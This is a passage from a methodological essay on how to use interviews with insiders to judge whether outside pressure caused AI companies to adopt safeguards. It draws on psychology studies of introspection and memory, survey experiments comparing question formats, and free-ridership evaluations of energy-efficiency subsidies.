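An official's passing remark at a conference could work like the moving cord. An employee who proposes outside testing a month later may honestly say that the idea just came to her, which would push her answer towards Y(0) = 1. Staff could also make the opposite error, as with the useless hint. They may credit a well-known lawsuit for a new safeguard because it is an obvious explanation, even if the company had already decided to adopt the safeguard. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when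 the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, so insiders should answer more accurately about conspicuous pressure that really worked than about subtle pressure.

Suggesting the right answer to people may not help either. Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks. Those who believed the pill caused palpitations and trembling accepted four times as much current as those who could blame only the shocks for such symptoms. Yet only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the researchers explained the theory, participants typically replied that many people probably did think that way, but they themselves had not. An executive who says that pressure moves most companies but not hers may be just as sincere, but her denial is weak evidence that pressure played no part.

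Critics soon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and that some of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. They thought it more useful to ask when people know their own reasons than whether they ever do.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested one favourable case. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more for accurate answers, did clearly worse. Told about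 the design for homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44.

This is encouraging for interviewers, because a manager who knows how much weight she gave the threat of a law, compared with everything else, can work out whether she would have decided differently without it. But the participants had just made their choices, knew from the start that they should notice how they were choosing, and had the possible reasons listed in front of them. An executive looking back two years at a single decision, made over months with a dozen colleagues, has none of these advantages and can report only her own reasons.

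### Memories that follow present opinions

Insiders may also forget what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, who asked American high school students their opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools for racial integration. A week or two later, they brought together groups of three students who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it.

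The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that their answers would be checked against the first questionnaires. Students who had not been through the discussion remembered accurately. Among those who had, the original supporters of busing remembered, on average, having opposed it. They even remembered being more opposed than the original opponents did. No student said that the discussion had changed their mind.

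If the same thing happens at an AI company, staff who have come to believe in outside testing will remember having wanted it before anyone pressed for it, which pushes their answers towards Y(0) = 1. A former employee who has since lost faith in the company may remember doubting its intentions from the start and conclude that only pressure could have made it adopt the safeguard, which pushes her answer towards Y(0) = 0.

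This error is more troublesome than a bad guess about a counterfactual because it distorts the facts the guess depends on. The students were wrong about what they had written themselves only a week or two before the discussion. A manager who says that nobody on her team opposed the safeguard appears to be reporting an event, but may be describing what the team thinks now.

### Shares of a joint effort

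People who work on something together tend to overestimate their own part in it. In a study published in 1979, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked the spouses in 37 married couples to rate separately their own responsibility for 20 activities, such as making breakfast. For 16 of the 20, the two spouses' claims added up, on average, to more than the whole. People found it easier to think of examples of what they had done themselves. Vanity was probably not the main reason, since the pattern extended to unflattering activities such as causing arguments.

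The direction of this error depends on the respondent's job. An engineer remembers months of design work and tends towards Y(0) = 1, while a campaigner remembers months of petitions and tends towards Y(0) = 0. Officials may make a related mistake. Scholars of international politics have described how leaders wrongly see a foreign state's action as a response to their own. Similarly, a minister who wrote to a company in April will naturally see its June announcement as a response to the letter.

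The couples' study applies imperfectly to causes, though, because shares of the housework must add up to 100 percent and effects need not. If a company needed both the engineer's workable scheme and the ministry's request, each was decisive, so claims that seem to total more than 100 percent do not prove that anyone is exaggerating.

### Detailed alternatives seem likelier

The errors so far come from the respondent, but an interviewer can also cause one by describing an alternative history in detail. In one experiment reported in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017; first published in 2001), professional observers of world politics judged how likely it had been, at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that the crisis would end peacefully or violently. Some first divided the violent endings into narrower ones, according to how far the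 fighting spread, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. They judged violence more likely than those who had treated it as a single possibility.

Suppose an engineer says there was a 70 percent chance that her company would have adopted outside testing without pressure, and so a 30 percent chance that it would not. The interviewer then asks about particular ways the plan could have failed. She gives 15 percent to a budget cut, 20 percent to a rival's launch that pulled her team onto other work, and 15 percent to a veto from the chief executive. These add up to a 50 percent chance of failure, so if nobody asks her to revise the 70, her probabilities total 120 percent.

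Detailed questions about how the plan might have failed push the insider's answer towards Y(0) = 0, and detailed questions about how it might have survived push it towards Y(0) = 1. An insider biased by hindsight has probably forgotten how many ordinary things can stop a project, so thinking of them may make her estimate more accurate. But it is hard to know when to stop, since anyone with enough imagination can keep adding ways to fail.

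Some respondents will hardly change their answers when an interviewer supplies details. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts tended to reject stories in which history nearly went another way when these undermined their preferred explanation of the past. The tendency was strongest among experts who liked simple and settled explanations. A campaigner convinced that companies never restrain themselves would probably dismiss even a detailed account of a company adopting testing unprompted, and a loyal executive would probably dismiss an account in which the company quietly dropped the plan. Supplying details may therefore shift open-minded respondents but not dogmatic ones.

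### Strategic answers

Respondents may also give answers they know are wrong. A company that opposes a bill on outside testing gains from saying it would have tested anyway, because that makes the law look unnecessary. In the same month, it might have to explain to investors why testing delayed a profitable release, and then it gains from saying it had no choice. A company that wants a law to bind its rivals also has reason to emphasize outside pressure, because it can then argue that competition prevents any company from acting alone.

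Officials like to claim credit in front of voters and whoever sets their budgets. Liz Kendall's claim of victory over Grok's image editing fits that motive, though it may also be true. But officials sometimes prefer to call a safeguard voluntary, especially if they had no legal power to demand it or will need the company's cooperation again. An official who wants new powers may even say that polite requests achieved nothing.

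Advocates need victories to show their funders, but their campaign can lose urgency once they declare victory. To avoid this, they may call the safeguard cosmetic. That describes the safeguard's quality but not whether pressure caused it, so it can be response substitution, in which someone answers a different question from the one asked.

| Respondent | Likely pull | Reason | Sign that it is at work |
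|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | "We would have done it anyway" when opposing a law; "we had no choice" when explaining a cost | Unprompted action makes a law look needless; investors forgive a cost that was unavoidable | The account given to legislators differs from the one given to investors |
| Safety staff | Usually "we had planned it"; sometimes "only pressure got it approved" | The first earns their team credit; the second helps them against reluctant colleagues | They describe the proposal at length but are vague about who approved it and why |
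| Former staff | "Only pressure moved them" after a bitter exit; "we would have done it anyway" if they still hold shares or built the safeguard | A grievance, or a stake in the company's reputation or their own | Their account of the same meeting changed after they left |
| Officials | "They did it because we asked" when seeking credit; "it was voluntary" when they need goodwill | Budgets and elections reward results; companies dislike looking coerced | They describe their request precisely but cannot say what the company had planned before it |
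| Advocates | "Our campaign won this" to funders; "nothing has really changed" to the public | Funders reward success; supporters respond to unfinished business | A fundraising letter and a press release disagree about the same safeguard |

None of these signs proves dishonesty. A former employee's account may change because she has learned something new or no longer fears for her job. An agreement with her old employer may still keep her from saying all she knows. Executives and campaigners also have reasons to tell the truth, since a journalist or a court may later obtain the documents.

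Honest errors and strategic ones often produce the same answer. A safety engineer who credits her own team may be protecting its budget, or she may just remember her own work best. A promise of confidentiality could change her answer only if she is protecting the budget. Asking her which it is would not be much use either. Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Even a campaigner who understands a company's motives well may not recognise her own.

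### Pressure remembered as the company's own idea

An insider can be honest, have a document to support her and still miss the influence of outside pressure. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example proposed outside testing a year before the ministry asked for it, because she had read an article saying that governments would probably demand such testing soon and she wanted the company to be ready. By the time of the interview, she has forgotten the article. She remembers having the idea, and the project plan has her name on it and a date well before the ministry's request.

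The insider is right in one sense when she says the company would have done it anyway. Without the ministry's letter, it would still have had outside testing, so Y(0) = 1 if only the letter is removed. But if nobody had expected governments to step in, she might never have proposed the testing, in which case Y(0) = 0. The plan's early date would normally count strongly in her favour, but it can't show whether she would have made the proposal without that expectation. Dür described European farm officials who shape proposals around the reaction they expect from farm lobbies, and their paperwork could be equally misleading.

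Laboratory experiments have reproduced parts of this process, though not over years inside a company. Maier's participants lost track of where an idea came from, and the students in the busing study did not notice that someone had changed their minds. In a third experiment, published by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in 1970, people wrote an essay against their own views. In such experiments, people who felt free to refuse typically moved towards the position they had defended, while those who were coerced or heavily bribed did not. When Bem and McConnell asked their participants what they had thought a week earlier, those whose attitudes had changed said they had held their new view all along.

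Nisbett and Wilson agreed with the psychologist Harold Kelley that people change their opinions to explain what they were pressured into doing only if they fail to notice the pressure. Someone who realizes that the experimenter talked her into writing an essay has no need to explain it by changing her opinion. If that is right, insiders are most likely to mistake gentle pressure for their own conviction. People usually remember a court order, but a colleague's remark that regulators will eventually ask about testing can sound like common sense. The difference between gentle and obvious pressure may be smaller than it once seemed, because a large 2024 replication found that attitudes shifted by similar amounts whether or not people felt free to refuse.

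Anticipation could also distort comparisons between companies. A company that follows politics closely may adopt a safeguard because it expects regulation, before anybody asks for it, and its staff will remember acting on principle. Staff at a slower rival that responds to the same threat only after a public row will remember being forced. Interviews would then make the first company look independent of outside pressure, when it had only reacted sooner.

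However, not every early plan was a response to anticipated pressure. An engineer who worries that a model could help someone build a weapon will often expect governments to worry about it too, but the danger alone may have been enough to make her act. A critic could claim that the people behind any plan, however early, were really thinking of regulators, so the critic also needs evidence, such as a memo from the time that gives an expected law as a reason for starting the work.

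## Defining the counterfactual and wording the question

Respondents asked "Would it have happened anyway?" have to decide for themselves what "it" and "anyway" mean. To get comparable answers, a researcher has to specify which pressure respondents should imagine removed, what else stays the same, how strong a safeguard must be to count, and by what date it would have to be adopted.

### By what date, and how strong

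Suppose a company began outside testing in June under pressure. An engineer there thinks it had no chance of starting that early without that pressure, but a 30 percent chance of starting within the next six months, 60 percent within 12 and 85 percent within 24. If an interviewer asks whether the company would have done it anyway, she could truthfully answer no if she is thinking of the next six months, or yes if she is thinking of the next two years. Two engineers with the same beliefs could therefore give opposite answers.

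The company had testing from June, so the expected effect of the pressure at each later date is 1 minus the engineer's probability that Y(0) = 1.

| Months after June | Chance of testing without pressure | Expected effect of the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 0.70 |
| 12 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 24 | 85% | 0.15 |

Her numbers also give an estimate of how much time the pressure gained. If her probability rises in a straight line between the dates, the average chance that the company still had no testing is 85 percent over the first six months, 55 percent over the next six and 27.5 percent over the last twelve. The expected time without testing in the first two years is therefore 6 × 0.85 + 6 × 0.55 + 12 × 0.275, or about 11.7 months. For a company that releases several models a year, those months may matter more than whether it would eventually have adopted testing.

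When the engineer said 85 percent, she might have meant any outside access, such as two days with an unfinished model. She might say 40 percent if asked about a team that gets two weeks with the finished model and may publish its findings. A campaigner who has the stronger version in mind will seem to disagree with her, even if the two of them would give the same number for each version. The researcher should therefore write down the minimum that counts as the safeguard. If the study is about whether the safeguard would have lasted, the definition should also require that it was still in force at some later date.

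### Which pressure, and what stays the same

Asking about the removal of only one pressure at a time can hide an effect. Suppose the company faced a ministry's request and a month of public criticism, and either would have been enough to make it act. An interviewer who asks only about removing each in turn will conclude that neither mattered, though the company would have done nothing if both had been absent. The interviewer also needs to ask about removing them together.

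A company may act on pressure it only expects, so the interviewer should specify whether its executives still think a law is coming in the hypothetical scenario. The interviewer must also specify what happened to the bill, because "without the law" could mean that legislators defeated it, that it is still pending, or that nobody ever introduced it, and a company might behave differently in each case.

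Most outside pressure has its own cause, and a respondent asked to imagine that the pressure never happened may imagine that its cause never happened either. In the dispute over ChatGPT's parental controls, one person might imagine that the teenager had died but the parents never sued. Another might imagine that the teenager had never died, which would also remove any alarm the death caused inside OpenAI. A study of the lawsuit's effect needs the first version. Respondents may also overlook pressure that reached their company through a competitor. If a campaign targeted both companies, pushing the competitor into outside testing that the respondent's company then copied, the campaign still caused the result. A respondent who removes the pressure on her own company but leaves the competitor's testing in place will understate the campaign's effect.

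The usual question is:

> Would the company have introduced outside testing anyway?

If the criticism followed an incident in March, a more precise version might be:

> Suppose that between March and June the ministry had not asked any AI company for outside testing, and no campaigner or journalist had called for it. The incident in March still happened, and the company still expected governments to require testing eventually. What is the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that by June of the following year the company would have been giving an outside team at least two weeks with every new model before release?

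This question is hard to take in by ear, so the respondent should have it in writing. Respondents still have to guess, but they are all guessing about the same scenario.

### Why "did it make a difference?" misleads

A researcher who specifies all of this can still spoil it by asking how much difference the pressure made. That is a *change question*, which asks whether, or how much, something made a difference. A *two-step question*, which survey researchers call the counterfactual format, asks what happened and then, separately, what would have happened otherwise. The researcher then calculates the difference.

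Pollsters often use change questions. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, JMC Analytics asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said more likely. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) suggested that these voters meant they supported Moore anyway, not that the allegations had won them over.

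This is response substitution, an idea that the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker proposed. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* gives their example of a diner who is angry about a restaurant's service. When someone asks her about the food, she marks it down to express her opinion of the restaurant.

People interviewed about a safeguard face the same temptation. When asked "Did the campaign make a difference?", a campaigner may say that the cause was just, and an executive may say that the company has always cared about safety. Both may be sincere, but neither has said whether the company would have adopted the safeguard without outside pressure, which is Y(0).

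If people misuse change questions in this way, letting them express their opinion in a separate question should reduce the misuse. Graham and Coppock tested this by asking a random subset of respondents how much they supported a politician or policy before asking how a piece of information had changed that support. The extra question cut the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, which corrects some of the published figures, reports reductions of 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents. This pattern fits the theory, since independents probably had less loyalty to express, but the estimate for them is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

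### An accusation against a politician

To find out which kind of question was more accurate, Graham and Coppock estimated the true effects with an experiment. They chose information that few respondents would already have known and showed it to a random half of one group. The difference between the two halves' average ratings is an unbiased estimate of the information's effect. Everyone in that group then guessed how they would have answered if they had been in the other half, which was the second step of the two-step question. A separate random group answered the change question.

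One item was about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Respondents read a short profile of Cornish, with or without the accusation, and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to support him.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change question: "less likely" to support Cornish | 87% | 24% |
| Change question: "no change" | 11% | 57% |
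| Two-step question: average effect, in scale points | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Experiment: average effect, in scale points | 0.02 | −2.01 |

Democrats rated Cornish at about 2.7 whether or not they had read the accusation, so most of those who said "less likely" were probably expressing a dislike they would have had anyway. Republicans had far more support to withdraw, and the accusation led them to withdraw it. Anyone relying on the change question would conclude nearly the opposite, that the accusation had lost Cornish support among Democrats and hardly any among Republicans.

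The two-step question correctly showed a larger loss among Republicans, but its estimate was only about half the true size. Republicans who had read the accusation gave Cornish 3.31 on average and guessed that they would otherwise have given 4.48, while Republicans who had not read it gave 5.32 (Graham and Coppock 2020, *Supplementary materials for Asking About Attitude Change*). The first group's guesses implied a loss of 1.17 points, compared with an actual loss of 2.01, even though they had read the accusation only moments before. They were in much the same position as company insiders, who have experienced an event and must imagine its absence.

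### Twenty comparisons

Graham and Coppock made 20 comparisons of this kind, analysing ten pieces of information separately for Democrats and Republicans. The change question gave the wrong sign for the effect in 12 of them and the two-step question in 3. They originally wrote that in all three of those errors, neither the two-step estimate nor the experimental one could be distinguished from zero. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects this to two of the three. In the third, Cornish among Democrats, the two-step question showed a clear loss of support that the experiment did not find.

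The count of 12 somewhat overstates how badly the change question failed, because the sign of an effect means little when the effect may be zero. Most of the samples were small (the Cornish experiment had 103 Democrats and 73 Republicans), and only nine of the 20 experimental estimates in Graham and Coppock's supplement are clearly different from zero. Among those nine, the change question had the wrong sign four times and the two-step question never did. This still favours the two-step question, but by a narrower margin than 12 to 3.

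In the same figures, the two-step question's estimate differed significantly from the experiment's in six of the 20 comparisons, and it was too small in all six. For example, when Democrats learned that Barack Obama had banned the torture of detainees, their support for such a ban rose by 0.82 points on a six-point scale, but their two-step answers implied a rise of only 0.21. If insiders err in the same way, their answers will understate how much outside pressure mattered.

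Graham and Coppock recommended treating two-step answers as a measure of what respondents believe about an effect. They did not claim that people know their own counterfactuals, and these beliefs may be wrong.

They also tried combining both steps in one question, with answers such as "Support, but would have opposed". This seemed to do worse than asking the steps separately, and on one item it appeared to do even worse than the change question. The benefit therefore seems to come from making people think about one situation at a time.

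A later survey adapted the method to a news event that most people already knew about. In June 2023, soon after federal prosecutors charged Donald Trump with mishandling classified documents, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025, *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*) surveyed 5,011 Americans and randomly assigned each person one of the two formats. Asked the change question, 43 percent of Republican primary voters said the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump in the primary and 16 percent said less likely, which implied a gain. Those who got the two-step version put their chance of voting for Trump at 64.1 percent on average and thought they would have said 65.7 percent if they had not known about the indictment, which implied a small loss.

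This survey had no experiment to reveal the true effect, so it cannot show which format was right. But the answers again suggest response substitution, because the formats produced sharply different results among people who planned to vote in either party's primary, and much less different results among those who planned to vote in neither.

Barari and colleagues also worried that people asked two similar questions in a row might base the second answer on the first, or repeat it without thinking. Sixty-nine percent of the Republican primary voters gave the same number twice. Many may have meant it, but the figure is high enough to justify putting other questions between the two.

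### Trump's conviction

The two-step question did badly in a later test. When a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felony counts of falsifying business records on 30 May 2024, the polling firm YouGov was re-interviewing a panel of about 6,000 people, some of whom answered just before the verdict and some just after. *Measuring the Effects of Campaign Events* (Walker, Gerber, Huber and Lockhart, *Political Science Research and Methods*, 2026) used this timing to compare three ways of estimating the verdict's effect on people who had supported Trump four weeks earlier.

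- After the verdict, more than 60 percent of these supporters answered a change question by saying that it made them more likely to vote for Trump.
- Before the verdict, the researchers had asked them how they would vote if the jury found Trump guilty and how they would vote if it did not. About 10 percent would have supported Trump only after an acquittal, which implied a loss of about 10 points.
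- The panel itself, which compared people's voting intentions before and after the verdict, showed almost no change. The estimate was a gain of 1.5 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Part of the disagreement could arise because the three methods measure different things. Let p be the chance of a conviction as a voter saw it beforehand, Y(1) her support for Trump after a conviction and Y(0) her support after an acquittal. Walker and colleagues assumed that her support before the verdict already reflects both possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks they are:

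pY(1) + (1 − p)Y(0).

The panel measures how far she moves from that point to Y(1). If nothing else changes in the meantime, the movement is

Y(1) − [pY(1) + (1 − p)Y(0)] = (1 − p)[Y(1) − Y(0)].

The two-step question is meant to measure all of Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between being certain of a conviction and being certain of an acquittal. The panel would show only a fifth of that difference for a voter who had thought a conviction 80 percent likely, because she had made most of the adjustment beforehand. The change question is meant to measure the same movement as the panel, but the respondent has to work it out.

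The formula applies to safeguards too. A company that thinks a testing law is 80 percent likely to pass may do most of its preparation before the vote. Someone who compares the company a week before the vote and a week after will see little change and may conclude that the law did nothing. A two-step question can capture the whole effect if it is about a world in which the bill had definitely failed.

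In Trump's case, though, expectations cannot explain the gap. To reduce a 10-point loss to nearly nothing, almost every voter would have needed to be sure of a conviction. If the supporters who said they would leave Trump over a conviction meant it, they must have expected an acquittal, because they still supported him. Many of them should then have left after the verdict. But among those who answered just before the verdict, support had already fallen to about 66 percent, compared with 94 percent among Trump's unconditional supporters, and the verdict did not widen that difference. Walker and colleagues concluded that these people had been weak supporters all along. They seem to have used the hypothetical question to express that weak support, which suggests that the two-step format reduces response substitution without eliminating it.

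The researchers asked their two-step question before the verdict, so both of its halves were hypothetical. When a company has already adopted a safeguard, only one outcome is hypothetical, and records can confirm the other. The Trump result is therefore stronger evidence against asking insiders to predict a company's response to future pressure than against asking them about the past. But hindsight bias can affect answers about the past, while it cannot affect predictions. The two sets of results also do not suggest a simple correction, because the two-step question tended to understate effects in Graham and Coppock's experiments but overstated the effect in the Trump study.

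### Imagining an experience

People also misjudge how they would react to things they have not tried, even small and familiar ones. *Assessing Measurement Error in Hypothetical Questions* (Kaderabek and Sinibaldi, 2022) studied a trial within the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, a regular survey of Americans with doctorates in science and engineering. Nearly all of the 3,900 people in the trial had taken part in the previous round. Two-thirds received a new version of the questionnaire that included some of their earlier answers for them to confirm or update. The rest received the usual version and were asked how they would have felt about the new one.

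Among people who had used the pre-filled questionnaire, 72 percent were very comfortable seeing their old answers, but only 50 percent of those who had to imagine using it thought they would have been. The second group also expected more annoyance, concern and confusion than the first group reported, even though they had little reason to distort their answers and already knew the survey well. Still, Kaderabek and Sinibaldi pointed out that the organizers would have made the same decision from the hypothetical answers alone, because most of those were favourable too. A rough answer may therefore be good enough when the choice is not close.

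The result suggests a danger for studies of safeguards. An engineer who has worked with outside testers for two years may know that they caused little trouble. If nobody had pressed the company to let them in, its executives would have had to decide without that experience, and they might have expected leaks and delays. If the engineer judges the decision by what she knows now, she will overestimate the chance that they would have let the testers in unprompted. The interviewer should remind her that the executives would have had only their expectations to guide them.

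### A recommended wording

No experiment has tested the following questions as a set. They apply the lessons above to the invented case of outside testing. A researcher would replace the dates and details with those of the real case. Evaluators of energy subsidies use longer sets of questions for a similar purpose.

1. *What do you think of the company's outside testing, and of the people who called for it?* This gives respondents a place to express approval or resentment, so that they have less need to do so later. The researcher does not use the answer to estimate the effect.

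2. *What access do outside testers now have, and when did they first get it?* This is the first step of the two-step question. It also shows whether the respondent has the same version of the safeguard in mind as the researcher, and records can correct her if she is wrong.

3. *At the start of March, what had the company already decided, paid for or scheduled?* The answer reminds the respondent of the evidence she needs for her guess. It also separates the two steps, which may make her less likely to repeat herself or to start from what actually happened.

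4. *Suppose that between March and June the ministry had not asked any AI company for outside testing, and no campaigner or journalist had called for it. The incident in March still happened, and the company still expected governments to require testing eventually. Its executives had no experience of working with outside testers. What is the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that the company would have been giving an outside team at least two weeks with every new model before release by this December? By next June? By the June after that?*

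5. *What are the three chances if any outside access before release counts, however short?* Without this question, a respondent who thinks the company would have adopted a weaker version has to choose between a misleading yes and a misleading no.

6. *How would your answers to the fourth question change if only the ministry's request had been missing? If only the public criticism had been missing? If both had been missing and nobody at the company had expected a law either?* The first two versions show whether the respondent thinks one pressure could have replaced the other. The last covers pressure that worked through anticipation.

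The fourth question is the most important. The phrase "any AI company" removes the pressure on rivals as well, so the respondent does not imagine her company copying a competitor that had given way. Keeping the incident in the scenario separates its effect from the effect of the criticism that followed. Because she answers in percentages, she does not have to decide how likely something must be before she can say it would have happened. The researcher never asks her whether the pressure made a difference, but can use the three dates to distinguish a safeguard that pressure brought forward by a few months from one that the company might never have adopted without it.

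Asking about every combination would be tiring, so the interviewer might ask a busy executive the sixth question for one date only. The interviewer can also check the answers for consistency. The chance of having adopted the safeguard cannot fall as the deadline moves later, as long as the question is about adopting it and not about keeping it. The chance of the two-week version also cannot exceed the chance of any access at all. If an engineer gives 60 percent for December and 50 percent for the following June, she may have misunderstood the question, or she may think the company would have started testing and then dropped it. The interviewer can ask her which she meant during the interview.

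## A tested precedent in energy-saving subsidies

Many American utilities pay households and firms to buy efficient equipment, such as furnaces, motors and lighting. Customers usually fund these programmes through their bills, so regulators want to know how much energy the payments really save. Some recipients, whom evaluators call *free riders*, would have bought the same equipment without the money, so for them Y(0) = 1.

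Evaluators mostly look for free riders by asking recipients what they would have done. Froio, Kumar and Felder (2020) analysed 120 studies from 2006 to 2018 and found that most estimates of free riding came from surveys. Many states credit a programme only with its *net savings*, which in the simplest version are

measured savings × (1 − share due to free riders).

A utility that earns a bonus for saving energy can therefore lose money when its customers say they would have bought the equipment anyway. Energy Trust of Oregon, which subsidises energy-saving equipment, also uses customers' answers to decide when to change or end a subsidy.

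These surveys are closer to the AI case than the studies of trainees and small businesses, because someone inside a firm has to say what the firm would have done without one outside influence.

### From the interview to the score

*Estimating Net Savings* (Violette and Rathbun, 2017) describes the usual procedure. It was written for the Uniform Methods Project, a US Department of Energy effort to set out standard ways of evaluating these programmes. The evaluator first finds the person who made the decision and asks warm-up questions to help her recall the order of events. The interview should take place as soon as possible after installation. Energy Trust phones customers about a month after they receive their cheque, when they still remember the project and the person responsible is more likely to answer. In 2012 the calls averaged five minutes.

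The evaluator then asks separately about different things the subsidy could have changed:

- *Likelihood:* how likely the firm was to install the equipment without the programme.
- *Timing:* whether it would have done so at the same time or later.
- *Quantity:* how many units it would have bought.
- *Efficiency:* whether it would have chosen the same model or a less efficient one.

A firm that would have bought six of its ten efficient motors without the subsidy is a free rider for those six. If it would otherwise have bought all ten two years later, the subsidy produced two years of savings.

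Respondents also rate how much the subsidy, the programme's advice and other factors influenced them. These ratings resemble the change questions that did badly in experiments on question wording, while the likelihood item resembles the second half of a two-step question. Evaluators often combine the influence ratings with the likelihood item.

Sometimes the customer cannot know what the programme changed. For example, the programme may have persuaded a contractor to recommend efficient equipment, and the customer may remember only the contractor's advice. California's procedure for large business projects therefore includes interviews with equipment sellers. When a customer says a seller strongly influenced the decision, the seller's answers count towards the score.

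For the largest projects, California's evaluators also read the programme's files, which may include letters from the utility's staff recording what the customer had planned to do without the subsidy. They interview other employees of the customer's firm, sometimes in other states, and sellers' experts from other states where the same equipment is used, in some cases without a rebate. They use this evidence to try to construct a consistent account of the decision that supports the score.

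### One firm, four scores

A hypothetical firm says there was a 60 percent chance it would have bought the same equipment without the subsidy. It also rates the subsidy's influence at 8 out of 10, which the evaluator converts into 20 percent free riding (1 − 8/10). Averaging the two gives a free-riding estimate of 40 percent. If the equipment saves 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the programme gets credit for 60,000.

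Illinois, whose rules Violette and Rathbun summarized, allows two ways of scoring influence. One is the conversion just used. The other compares the highest rating for any part of the programme with the highest rating for anything else. If the firm gave 9 out of 10 to the age of its old equipment, the influence score becomes 1 − 8/(8 + 9), or 53 percent, and the average rises to 56 percent. (Illinois also has respondents divide 100 points between the programme and other factors, which this example leaves out.)

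Energy Trust scores intention by category, according to *Energy Trust Free Ridership Methodology* (Degens, Castor and Kociolek, 2013). A business scores 100 percent if, without the programme, it would have done exactly the same thing and found the money to do it, 50 percent if it would have kept some of the efficient features, and zero if it would have kept none of any significance. The other half of the score comes from whichever part of the programme the business rated most influential, on a scale of 1 to 5. The invented firm might well choose "exactly the same" and give an influence rating of 4. It would then score 100 percent on intention and 25 percent on influence, for an average of 62.5 percent.

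Violette and Rathbun also reproduced a scoring table with six yes-or-no questions from a 2012 guide. A firm that had not yet ordered the equipment, but would have installed all of it at the same efficiency and was planning to do so soon, scores 25 percent if it had no budget for the project and 50 percent if it had one. Under this rule, 50 percent is the highest possible score for a firm that had not already ordered or installed the equipment.

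| Scoring rule | Free-rider score | Savings credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood averaged with influence | 40% | 60,000 kWh |
| The same, with the other Illinois influence score | 56% | 44,000 kWh |
| Energy Trust | 62.5% | 37,500 kWh |
| Six yes-or-no questions | 25% | 75,000 kWh |

The firm's beliefs are the same in every row, yet the credited savings vary by a factor of two. Violette and Rathbun acknowledged that such scores are somewhat arbitrary. They recommended testing how much the results change under other reasonable rules and checking whether different evaluators score the same answers the same way.

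Some rules are also biased toward lower free-rider scores. When only the highest-rated part of the programme counts, asking about more parts can lower the score but never raise it. For example, a respondent who rates the subsidy at 2 out of 5 may rate a free technical study at 5, if the evaluator asks about it.

A more basic problem is that the 40 percent in the first row has no clear meaning. The firm's 60 percent is a probability that Y(0) = 1, but an importance rating of 8 out of 10 does not imply a 20 percent probability of anything. A study of safeguards would do better to use the respondent's stated probability as the estimate, and the influence rating only to check whether she understood the question.

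### Contradictory answers

Respondents sometimes say both that they would have done exactly the same thing without the subsidy and that the subsidy was extremely influential. Energy Trust scores this combination as 50 percent free riding. Degens and colleagues justified the choice with a principle associated with the mathematician Laplace, that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them as equally likely. They treated "don't know" similarly, using the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores the respondent could have had.

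The range is an honest way to handle "don't know", as long as the evaluator reports it along with the midpoint. The rule for contradictions is harder to defend, because the evaluator can ask what the respondent meant. *Current Methods in Free Ridership and Spillover Policy and Estimation* (2017), a review Energy Trust commissioned from PWP and Evergreen Economics, recommended that the interviewer read the two answers back and ask the respondent to clarify.

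The order of events can also show whether a rebate changed a customer's decision. In *Modeling Technology Adoption and DSM Program Participation Decisions*, Buller, Weisbrod and colleagues evaluated rebates that the Californian utility PG&E paid to businesses and farms. (DSM stands for demand-side management, the industry's term for such programmes.) They asked customers how far their decision had progressed when they first heard about the rebate. A customer who had already agreed with a contractor to install the equipment was probably a free rider, even if she called the rebate very important, because she may only have meant that she was very happy to receive it.

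Buller and colleagues also noticed that splitting the difference pushes estimates towards 50 percent. Suppose that 10 percent of customers are free riders, and that a fifth of customers give muddled answers, which the evaluator scores at 50 percent. If everyone else answers correctly, the estimate will be 18 percent. When the true figure is above 50 percent, the same rule makes the estimate too low.

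### How the surveys compare with other estimates

PG&E's evaluators estimated the rebates' effect in four ways, providing a rare chance to compare what customers said with what similar customers did. They surveyed 742 businesses that had received rebates and built a statistical model of customers' choices. For each type of equipment, the model estimated how customers chose between installing nothing, installing the equipment without a rebate, and installing it with one. The evaluators then removed the rebate option from the model and predicted what customers who had used it would have done instead.

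The third method was a survey of dealers and contractors, in PG&E's territory and in places without such programmes, about how their sales of efficient equipment had grown. The fourth compared the equipment of PG&E's electricity customers with that of businesses that bought only gas from PG&E and could not get the electricity rebates. These two methods also capture *spillover*, the savings a programme causes outside itself, for example when dealers start stocking efficient models and people without rebates buy them.

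| Method | Savings credited to the rebates | Includes spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Customer survey | 58% | No |
| Model of customers' choices | 73% | No |
| Dealer and contractor survey | 72–86% | Yes |
| Comparison with businesses not offered rebates | 75% | Yes |

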